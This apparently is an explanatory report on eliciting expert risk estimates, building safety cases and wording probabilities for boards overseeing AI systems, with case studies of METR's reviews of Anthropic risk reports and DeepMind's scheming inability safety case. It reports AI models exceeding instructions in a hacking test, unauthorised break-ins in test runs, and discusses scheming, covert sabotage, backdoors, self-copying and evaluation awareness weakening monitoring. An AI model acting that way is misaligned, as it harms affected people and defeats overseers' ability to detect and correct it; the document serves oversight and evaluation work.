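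A board that received only the mean would not know that two of the three experts gave estimates below the break-even point, or that the consultant's estimate accounted for 90% of the mean. If the consultant had said 20%, the mean would have risen to 7%, whereas the engineer could have said 0.01% without changing the rounded mean.

The median has the opposite fault. It would still be 1% if the consultant had said 90%, or if all three experts had said 1%, even though such agreement would reflect a quite different state of knowledge. The geometric mean depends on every answer, but responds to proportional rather than absolute differences, so it would have been less than half as large if the engineer had stayed at 0.01%. A single answer of zero would make it zero, whatever the other experts said.

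The mean suits a board that considers each expert equally likely to be right and wants to minimise expected losses. The median limits the effect of a careless or eccentric answer, and the geometric mean suits experts who are all estimating the same thing and tend to be too high or too low by some multiple. But staff who choose a rule after seeing the answers can pick the one that favours release. They should therefore choose it beforehand, and give the board all three experts' estimates and the reasons for them. The range "0.1% to 10%" is a poor substitute, because it omits the middle estimate and the fact that the highest came from the person whose job is recovering databases.

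### IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's classical model

The steps above closely follow the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Hemming sets out the sequence in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, from recruiting a diverse group to combining the group's second, anonymous estimates. For a quantity, such as the number of records lost, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess and how sure they are that the range contains the true value. Thinking about the extremes first makes people less overconfident.

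Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They put 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, asked them about 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, and compared their answers with what happened. The groups' pooled answers were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the second round improved on the first. This is good evidence for using the method on questions whose answers are soon known, but weaker evidence for using it on catastrophes, where nobody can score the answers.

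SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private judgements but ends with a single group judgement. The facilitator asks the experts to agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. A board gets one coherent answer, and the experts have to engage with each other's reasons to produce it. However, a forceful participant has more influence than under IDEA, and the final judgement may not show dissent. If the three experts settled on 2%, the board would have to read the minutes to learn that the consultant had started at 10%.

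The risk analyst Roger Cooke took another approach in his classical model, which weights experts by their past accuracy. Experts first answer "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. For the agent, a seed question might be how many days the typical customer in an insurer's files took to report a data loss. For each question, experts give a middle value, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

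These three values create four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true answers in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Cooke measures the departure from this pattern as

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i and pᵢ is the share that should have. For N questions, he compares 2N × D with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The resulting calibration score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

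If the true answers to 20 questions fell 1, 9, 9 and 1 across an expert's four intervals, the expert's calibration score would be 1. An overconfident expert who gave narrow ranges might get 4, 6, 6 and 4, which makes D about 0.31 and the calibration score about 0.006. Cooke then multiplies calibration by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff. Even if the second expert's information score were three times as high, the first would get about 55 times the weight.

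This is the only one of the three methods that bases experts' influence on their tested performance. Its weakness for AI is the seed questions, since someone who is excellent at judging past data losses can be poor at judging a new kind of agent. Weighting also solves less of the board's problem than it seems to. If the consultant did badly on the seed questions and received only 10% of the weight, with the rest split equally between the others, the weighted mean would be 1.5%, and two-thirds of that would still come from the consultant's estimate.

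### How nuclear regulators came to require it

In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft study of severe accidents at five nuclear plants. Such accidents were too rare to provide useful statistics, so the study relied heavily on expert judgement, and reviewers objected to the informal way the commission had gathered it. For the final version, in 1990, the study team used structured elicitation. It trained panels of specialists, had them discuss the evidence, questioned them individually and recorded their reasons. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes structured protocols as standard in high-stakes fields and cites the commission's 1990 work among its examples.

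A dispute over earthquake hazard showed how much the rule for combining experts' estimates could matter. In the late 1980s, a national laboratory and the electricity industry's research institute each estimated the hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States, and their averages differed widely. One of the laboratory's five specialists on ground shaking had pulled its mean well above what the other four implied, much as the consultant does with the agent. The commission and the industry then helped fund a committee, which published detailed guidance on running such panels in 1997. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the commission directed plants in the western states to use a demanding version of that procedure to reassess their earthquake hazard.

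### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The model had saturated most of the company's tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

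METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. In the staff survey, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey therefore could not distinguish fifteen people who each put the chance at 45% from fifteen who each put it at 1%, although a board would treat those two results very differently.

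Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five strongly, but pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in conversation than in a survey. The follow-up was also one-sided because it left out the other 11. If some of the five had misunderstood the threshold, some of the 11 probably had too.

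One of the five never directly gave an answer below 50%. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one, and expected the company to correct the report. The wording of the survey may also have encouraged low answers. Its introduction for staff described it as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

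METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original report. An overseer who accepted the report's conclusion would therefore have been right, but most of the reasons for that conclusion were not in the report. METR also thought the report's argument was too narrow, because AI could dramatically speed up research even while people still chose the direction of the research.

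The remedies METR proposed would take little effort. Anthropic could include an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let staff write any percentage. It could survey more people in neutral language, and state how long respondents had used the model and what access they had. It could also report all the first-round answers. Had it done so, the board would have learned that nearly a third of the panel initially disagreed.

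The system card also gave staff estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity. According to The Memo, these ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If all 16 people answered, the single estimate of 700% raised the mean from about 115% to 152%. The gap between the mean and the median was larger for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its card reported a median of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times among heavy users, according to wunan, a contributor to the forum LessWrong.

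### The twelvefold polls

Self-reported speed-ups kept growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported a poll of 130 researchers with a median speed-up of about four times, which the company thought was probably inflated. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted a fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff. It asked for a more precise definition of the speed-up and suggested that a third party interview the staff instead.

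METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji to say how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Emoji votes are weaker evidence than private estimates with written reasons, because colleagues can normally see earlier votes before adding their own and only people who feel like voting do so.

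The polls also measured how much faster researchers work, whereas an overseer needs to know how much faster the models improve. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait a week for the computers to run it, and the result may be useless. METR estimated that the models themselves were improving only about twice as fast.

The two figures are less contradictory than they look. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' labour. Part of the progress comes from using more computing power, so doubling the total means that improvements in algorithms must come two to three times as fast. In her simple model, those improvements depend equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

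rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power)

If computing power stays the same, two to three times the improvement requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She says the result lines up "surprisingly well" with the polls but calls it very uncertain. This agreement is a good reason not to dismiss the polls, but a model this loose would have fitted a poll average of 6 or 15 almost as well.

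Data on code output give some support for a smaller gain. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

### Why METR distrusts self-reports

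METR's doubts about surveys come partly from an experiment it ran in early 2025. It gave 16 experienced open-source developers real tasks and decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI tools. The tools increased the time tasks took by about 20%, but the developers believed afterwards that the tools had reduced it by about 20%.

The result is now a poor guide to how AI affects developers' speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 but came to distrust its data. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably removed many of those who gained most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably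 sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

The finding about self-assessment has held up better. Developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 on tasks they had just finished. Correcting for the same error would reduce a claimed twelvefold speedup to eightfold, which is still enormous, although nobody knows whether the error grows as the tools improve. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the exact figure than on the claim that Anthropic's staff are working much faster.

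The wording of a question can change the answer experts give. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times. A developer could truthfully report either figure to its board as "the productivity gain from AI".

### Panels on AI risk

Outside the companies, a few groups have begun to use more formal methods. Most are versions of the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. The nonprofit SaferAI follows the IDEA steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how SaferAI asks experts for written reasons and tells them they need not reach a consensus or change their minds.

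Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of different attacks, each of which multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of these models, linking each factor to an AI system's scores on hacking tests. A computer then drew values repeatedly from each expert's ranges to produce a distribution of possible annual damage.

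The experts gave fairly similar estimates of success rates but differed far more on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Their disagreement grew as the hacking tasks got harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable systems. Multiplying the four estimates together increases the uncertainty. If an expert is unsure of each estimate by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. If all the errors run in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of 81.

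In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated harm. But the human panel had covered only one of the models, and the researchers used language models to simulate experts for the other eight. The simulated experts' estimates were close to the human panel's for success rates but much lower for the other factors, and their ranges were narrower. An overseer who saw only those ranges could easily mistake a language model's tendency to give narrow ranges for agreement among specialists.

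Large expert panels are useful for broad questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 international experts to set priorities among AI risks, which could help a regulator decide where to look first. A board that has to make a decision about one model within days would probably learn more from five people who have used it.

More discussion does not always bring experts closer to agreement. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists and people with strong forecasting records spent months debating the chance of human extinction. The median final estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among forecasters. Averaging those figures would have hidden the most important finding, that two well-informed groups still differed by a factor of about eight after hearing each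 other's arguments.

### False precision

Critics object that putting numbers on such guesses makes them look like measurements. The mean of the three answers about the agent is 3.7%, but the second digit is meaningless because the answers differ by a factor of 100. People also tend to repeat a number without its caveats. Murray and colleagues share this concern and advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

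They publish the figures anyway, because experts can then see exactly where they disagree and correct each other, which they cannot do with purely qualitative assessments. The Anthropic survey supports this reasoning. METR could identify the survey's main weakness because the answer was given as "<50%". If the options had been "likely" and "unlikely", the problem would have been just as bad and much harder to see.

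A board still makes a judgement about probability when the numbers are left out. If it refuses to spend $400,000 on keeping deleted records for longer, it is acting as though the chance of a permanent loss were below 2%. A director who thinks the chance is 5% can challenge a stated estimate of 1%, but has no figure to challenge if the paper only describes the risk as acceptable.

The objection is right about how developers should report the numbers. Developers should round them, show each expert's estimate, and never report a combined figure alone. For the agent, the staff could write: "Our three experts put the chance of a permanent loss in the first year at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. They disagree mainly about how long customers take to notice missing records. We could ask 50 customers within three weeks." This is less precise than 3.7%, but it gives the board a way to find out which expert is closest.

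## Combining the evidence into one conclusion, and saying how sure it is

The developer of the record-keeping agent now has 3,000 test runs, an incident log and three expert estimates. The board wants to know whether the agent is safe enough to release. The staff have to argue from this evidence to a single answer, and say how much could still be wrong with their argument.

Engineers use a safety case to combine the evidence into one conclusion and say how sure it is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI developers have adopted the idea recently, and still disagree with safety engineers about how to write one.

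### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a top-level claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support. An argument at each step explains why the support is good enough. For the agent, the top-level claim might be that it will make no more than 25,000 wrongful deletions in its first year, which is the product team's limit. The staff could support it with five claims:

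1. In sessions of up to an hour, the agent wrongly deletes a record in fewer than 1 in 500 runs.
2. The rate is no higher on databases larger than those in the tests.
3. The rate is no higher when customers connect the agent to other software.
4. The one-hour limit on sessions works.
5. Customers will use the agent no more than 10 million times.

The evidence for the first claim is the 3,000 clean runs. The argument connecting this evidence to the claim is that the runs were independent, that they resembled real use, and that the graders caught about half of all failures. Writers often leave the argument out. Feakins and colleagues found a published framework that placed test evidence directly beneath the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without explaining why passing the tests would mean there was no risk.

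The staff then look for defeaters. Suppose someone notices that the graders' instructions mention only deleted records, so an agent that overwrote a record with blanks would have passed. The staff can plant 100 blanked records and count how many the graders flag. If the graders catch about half, as they do with ordinary deletions, the staff have answered the defeater. If they catch none, the staff must grade the runs again or narrow the claim.

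No one can settle every doubt before release. For example, customers might use the agent 20 million times. The company can accept this possibility as a residual doubt, but it should record who accepted it, why, and what would show that it was happening.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, sets a stricter standard. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. This standard is hard to meet for a language model because its developers are still learning how it behaves.

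An answer to a defeater can also turn out to be wrong. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs for unauthorised break-ins. An obvious defeater was that the search might have missed some, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it had. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set of runs that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

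Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found nothing else as severe. This answer is far better than the first, but it still depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of Claude.

### Five claims at 95%

Suppose the staff are 95% sure of each of the five claims, and the argument needs all of them. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five hold is

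0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Even if the staff don't know whether the claims are independent, they can put limits on the chance that all five hold. Each claim has a 5% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 25%, and the chance that all five hold is at least 75%. It is exactly 75% if no two claims ever fail together. It can't be more than 95%, because all five claims can't be more likely to hold than any one of them, and it reaches 95% if the claims always fail together.

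When a board reads "we are 95% confident in each claim", the conclusion may therefore deserve only 75% confidence. That figure is confidence in the argument, and the agent may be safe even if the argument fails, so it does not mean there is a 25% chance of breaking the limit. For example, if customers used the agent 11 million times, the fifth claim would be false, but the agent might still make only a few hundred wrongful deletions.

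The multiplication is the smaller problem. Suppose more testing raises every claim to 99%, so that all five hold with a probability of about 95% if they are independent. The staff reached these figures by assuming that the graders were looking for the right thing. If there is a 20% chance that they were missing blanked records, the first three claims share a weakness, because all of them depend on the same graders. Suppose that in that case the three stand or fall together, with even odds. The chance that all five claims hold becomes

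0.8 × 0.99⁵ + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.99² ≈ 0.86

Combining the five claims lowers overall confidence by four percentage points, and doubt about the graders lowers it by another nine. More runs would hardly help, because even if every claim were certain whenever the graders were sound, overall confidence could not exceed 90% until somebody checked the graders.

In the first calculation, dependence between the claims moves the total from 77% towards 95%, but only if the 95% figures already allow for the shared cause of failure. Staff who assess claims one at a time easily leave that cause out, so dependence can make the conclusion look more certain than it is.

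### DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top-level claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A developer that can show this inability does not have to prove that the model's goals are good, which is harder.

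DeepMind first argues that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then uses tests on stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

The second branch needs only one of its two claims to be true, which makes it stronger than one that needs every claim to be true. If DeepMind were 95% sure that the model lacked stealth and 95% sure that it lacked awareness, it could be 99.75% sure that the model lacked at least one of them, assuming independence. Without that assumption, it could still be at least 95% sure. But the tests are useful only if severe harm requires both abilities. If a reader is 70% sure that it does, even perfect test results cannot make them more than 70% sure of the argument.

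Much of the criticism in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) concerns this step. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on the public paper, with little contact with DeepMind. They found that DeepMind had assumed humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and had inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy.

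They also offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to a powerful system and a failure of the usual checks.

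The CrowdStrike example is better because Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion threshold for severe harm that the reviewers adopted. DeepMind could reply that both cases were accidents and that its claim was about deliberate, covert harm. But a misaligned model with access to an update system like CrowdStrike's might only have to act once, before anyone had reason to be suspicious, so this reply does not successfully defend the assumption.

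The reviewers praised DeepMind for being open about some possible defeaters but found that several remained unresolved. They also found undefined terms and unexplained links between steps. If DeepMind names a doubt without saying what became of it, a director cannot tell whether the company answered it, accepted it or put it aside for later.

Other gaps made it hard to say what the confidence applied to. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether "the model" included its tools, memory and filters. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also wanted to know how long the case would remain valid, because it depended on the model lacking situational awareness. DeepMind has a commercial reason to develop that ability, since it makes a product more useful.

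Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers obtain a precise definition of the safety property, a description of the system and its surroundings, the hazard analysis, and the period for which the safety case is valid. They also want reviewers to work out for themselves how the system could cause harm and compare the result with the developer's account. Some of their criticism of DeepMind's safety case may be harsh, because it could have been a research exercise. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment. A board should know this, which is why their first recommendation is to ask what decision a safety case supports.

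### Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment

The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It addresses the risk that a model will use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight pathways, including sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code for future models to use, and copying itself to outside computers. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) linked the change to the company's recent cybersecurity incidents.

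The argument has eight numbered claims:

| Claim | What Anthropic argues | Part of the risk it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Supports most of the other claims |
| 2 | Known misalignment has low expected harm | Problems already observed |
| 3 | Severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely | Hidden problems across many situations |
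| 4 | Severe, context-dependent misalignment of an unknown kind has low expected harm | Hidden problems in particular situations |
| 5 | The company would probably mitigate catastrophic harm | Known and context-dependent problems |
| 6 | It is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm | Hidden, pervasive problems |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Harm by routes outside the eight pathways |
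| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Sabotage by people or other models |

Anthropic adds up the risk from different kinds of misalignment. For each kind, it asks how likely the problem is to exist, how much harm it would do and whether the company would stop that harm. The conclusion may still hold if one claim is false. If Claim 3 were false, for example, the safeguards described in Claim 6 might still limit the harm.

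The conclusion depends most on Claim 1, which concerns covert capabilities, meaning a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight used to evaluate and control it. Much of the support for Claims 3, 4 and 5 is that Anthropic looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it, or that it would notice such behaviour in time. If a model could hide this behaviour, all three claims would weaken at once, and Claim 6 is only that mitigation is "somewhat likely". The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

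Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence: experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, an examination of the training process, and an alignment assessment that tests for bad goals and behaviour. It describes the problem as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line alone, but "very unlikely" overall. Combining the evidence in this way is legitimate if the four lines are independent, meaning that they would not all be wrong for the same reason.

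As a rough illustration, suppose that each of the four pieces of evidence would miss a badly misaligned model one time in three, and that a director starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model is badly misaligned. If the four are independent, four clean results reduce that chance to about 0.14%. If they always miss the same models, it falls only to about 3.6%. The evidence from earlier models and the alignment assessment both assume that misalignment would show itself, so the four are not fully independent.

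Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 had this kind of dependence. Its second claim relied on the alignment assessment, and its third was that the model could not undermine that assessment, so doubt about the third also weakened the second. In its review of that report, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive the assessment was, because evaluation awareness might have weakened it. The August report includes Claude's review of the argument, which may catch faulty reasoning but is poor evidence that Claude models are not hiding anything.

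Claim 5 relies partly on a chain of four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many of them would probably occur where Anthropic has monitoring, staff would probably detect at least one, and staff would then probably stop the harm. Each step assumes the earlier ones happened, so the probabilities multiply. If "probably" meant 80% at every step, the chain would have a 41% chance of holding. Each step would need to be about 95% likely for the chain to reach 80%. Anthropic might still stop the harm another way, so 41% would be a minimum, but the chain alone would not justify the word "likely".

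Claim 7 has the least evidence behind it, because nobody can test a list of dangers for ones they haven't thought of. Anthropic supports the claim essentially by saying that it thought carefully and that the eight pathways cover what it could foresee. It had earlier left its contractor platforms off the list of places to examine in a different part of its risk assessment.

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions.

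Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the review as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low. METR had similarly accepted the conclusion of another part of the February report but found the stated support inadequate. An overseer who heard only that METR agreed the risk was low would miss the criticism of Anthropic's method, which the company may use again on a more dangerous model.

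Limited access also reduces how much reassurance the review can give. Reviewers who work only from a developer's report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence in it, but not whether a search missed some transcripts, as the July search did. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to the work before Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

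### A number, a ranking or a narrative

When a board asks how sure the staff are, they could give a percentage, a ranked list of the weakest points or a prose explanation. Specialists have not settled which is best.

In an earlier paper, *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett and others applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put a number on their confidence, although trying to do so improved the argument. They suggested using language models as the expert panel to make the estimates easier to reproduce. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and the simulated experts in the cyberattack study gave narrower ranges than the human panel. The paper's more useful proposal was to rank defeaters so that staff investigate the most important ones first.

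Two reviewers of DeepMind's case weighed the evidence formally by asking how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Barrett and colleagues report that the exercise made the reviewers look carefully at the evidence, but that its outputs "were not directly useful".

Feakins and colleagues accept numbers and list confidence assessment among the normal features of a safety case. But they complain that AI developers tend to write the case when a model is finished and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engineers rely on design decisions made throughout development as well as on test flights without crashes. An AI developer would need a narrative to explain such decisions, since a percentage cannot convey why the company rejected one training method or changed another.

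Narratives have their own weakness, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety": the document confirms what its writers had already decided. Investigators found this fault in the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. Feakins and colleagues see a related worry in the work of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Prose can also leave the degree of confidence vague. In its pilot report on an earlier model, Anthropic (2025) was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent, dangerous goals, but added that its general points were not sufficient on their own and went on to analyse individual pathways. The second statement is more useful because a reader knows where the argument needed more support.

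Reports to most boards should start with the ranking. In the agent's case, directors can't act on the total of 86% alone. A ranking would put the graders at the top, because confirming that they catch blanked records would raise the total to 95%, while certainty about the session limit would add less than one point. The board could then spend two days on the graders before spending a month on anything else. Numbers are still useful where staff can derive them from data or compare them with a limit, and the narrative can explain the order of the ranking.

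The rankings depend on rough estimates. If the chance that the graders missed blanked records were 2% instead of 20%, checking for this would add only about one point. Staff should try a few plausible values and tell the board if the ranking changes.

### What the conclusion has to state

The agent's developer could put its conclusion to the board like this:

"We expect no more than 25,000 wrongful deletions in the first year. This applies to the current version of the agent, on English-language databases, in sessions of up to an hour. Our weakest point is the grading, because our graders may have missed records that the agent blanked out, and three of our five claims depend on their grades. We accepted the sales team's forecast of 10 million uses without checking it. This conclusion no longer holds if we retrain the agent, if use passes one million in any month, or if a customer reports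 a blanked record."

A director can disagree with any part of this. The scope prevents the sales team from citing the conclusion when offering the agent to a hospital in Brazil. Someone owns the accepted doubt, so the director can ask them about it. Staff are probably most tempted to omit the last sentence, because it commits them to reopening a decision they worked hard to get.

The argument in Anthropic's August risk report shows why that commitment should come early. Its evidence ran to July 15. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic published the risk report ten days after the disclosure and acknowledged that it had not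 yet reviewed the transcripts.

Anthropic released its own analysis on October 23, three days after METR's review of the August argument. The claim that known misalignment had low expected harm therefore stood for ten weeks while an important example of that misalignment awaited analysis. Overseers knew from the caveat that evidence was outstanding, but they also needed to know what Anthropic would have to find in those transcripts to withdraw the claim. A developer that sets this standard after reading the evidence can nearly always decide that its conclusion still holds.

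## Choosing words or numbers for the level of risk

The staff who built the record-keeping agent could tell their board that the chance of a customer permanently losing thousands of records is "very low", 1%, or between 0.1% and 10%. All three statements fit the same evidence, but directors will react to them differently. For decades, psychologists have studied how people interpret such statements, mostly in intelligence analysis and climate science.

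### How people read probability words

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a senior member of the office that produced the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their odds ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

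Kent questioned only a handful of people, so this was an anecdote, not an experiment. Its most useful detail is that his colleagues had all agreed to the sentence without discovering that they disagreed about how likely the attack was.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, tried to prevent such confusion by defining "very likely" as a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%, among other terms. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how well this worked in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). They showed sentences from the panel's work to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and asked what probability each one meant. Readers gave answers closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the numerical range was printed beside each word, their answers moved towards the panel's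 definitions and they distinguished the words better. The pattern held across 17 languages.

A vague word can frighten readers as well as reassure them. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 30% will think the risk is at least three times as large as the writer meant.

Defining risk terms in a glossary does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the US intelligence agencies' defined terms. Interpretations matched the official meanings 32% of the time without definitions and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets directly after the term. Readers who had to click for a table or hover over the term did little better than those given no definitions. If a developer defines "low" only near the start of a long report, most readers will probably apply their own meaning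 when they see the word later.

*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and both together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers conveyed the intended probability better than words, and combining the two did not improve on numbers alone. *Words or Numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) drew on this line of research to argue that intelligence agencies should give numerical probabilities.

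Words also steer decisions in a way numbers do not. In a 1999 study by Teigen and Brun, people decided whether to recommend a migraine treatment. About 90% recommended it when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only about a third did when told it was "quite uncertain" that it would. Readers gave the two phrases similar probabilities, but the first made them think about how the treatment might work and the second about how it might fail. Anthropic has repeatedly used the phrase "very low but not negligible", which draws attention both to the chance that the harm won't happen and to the chance that it will, so a director could sincerely quote either half.

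Most of these experiments tested members of the public on probabilities well above 1%. Directors may be better with numbers, but Kent's colleagues were professionals and still disagreed. There is less evidence about what readers infer when probabilities are very small, as they are in the catastrophes where they matter most, and little reason to expect readers to agree more.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

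Developers may worry that overseers will stop trusting them if they say how unsure they are. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a statistic, on a subject such as migration or unemployment, either alone, with a numerical range, or with only a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words rather than as a range.

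Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics in an international sample of 10,519 people. A numerical range slightly reduced trust in the figure and had no effect on trust in its source. A vague statement that uncertainty existed modestly reduced trust in both. The result held in smaller follow-up experiments on other topics.

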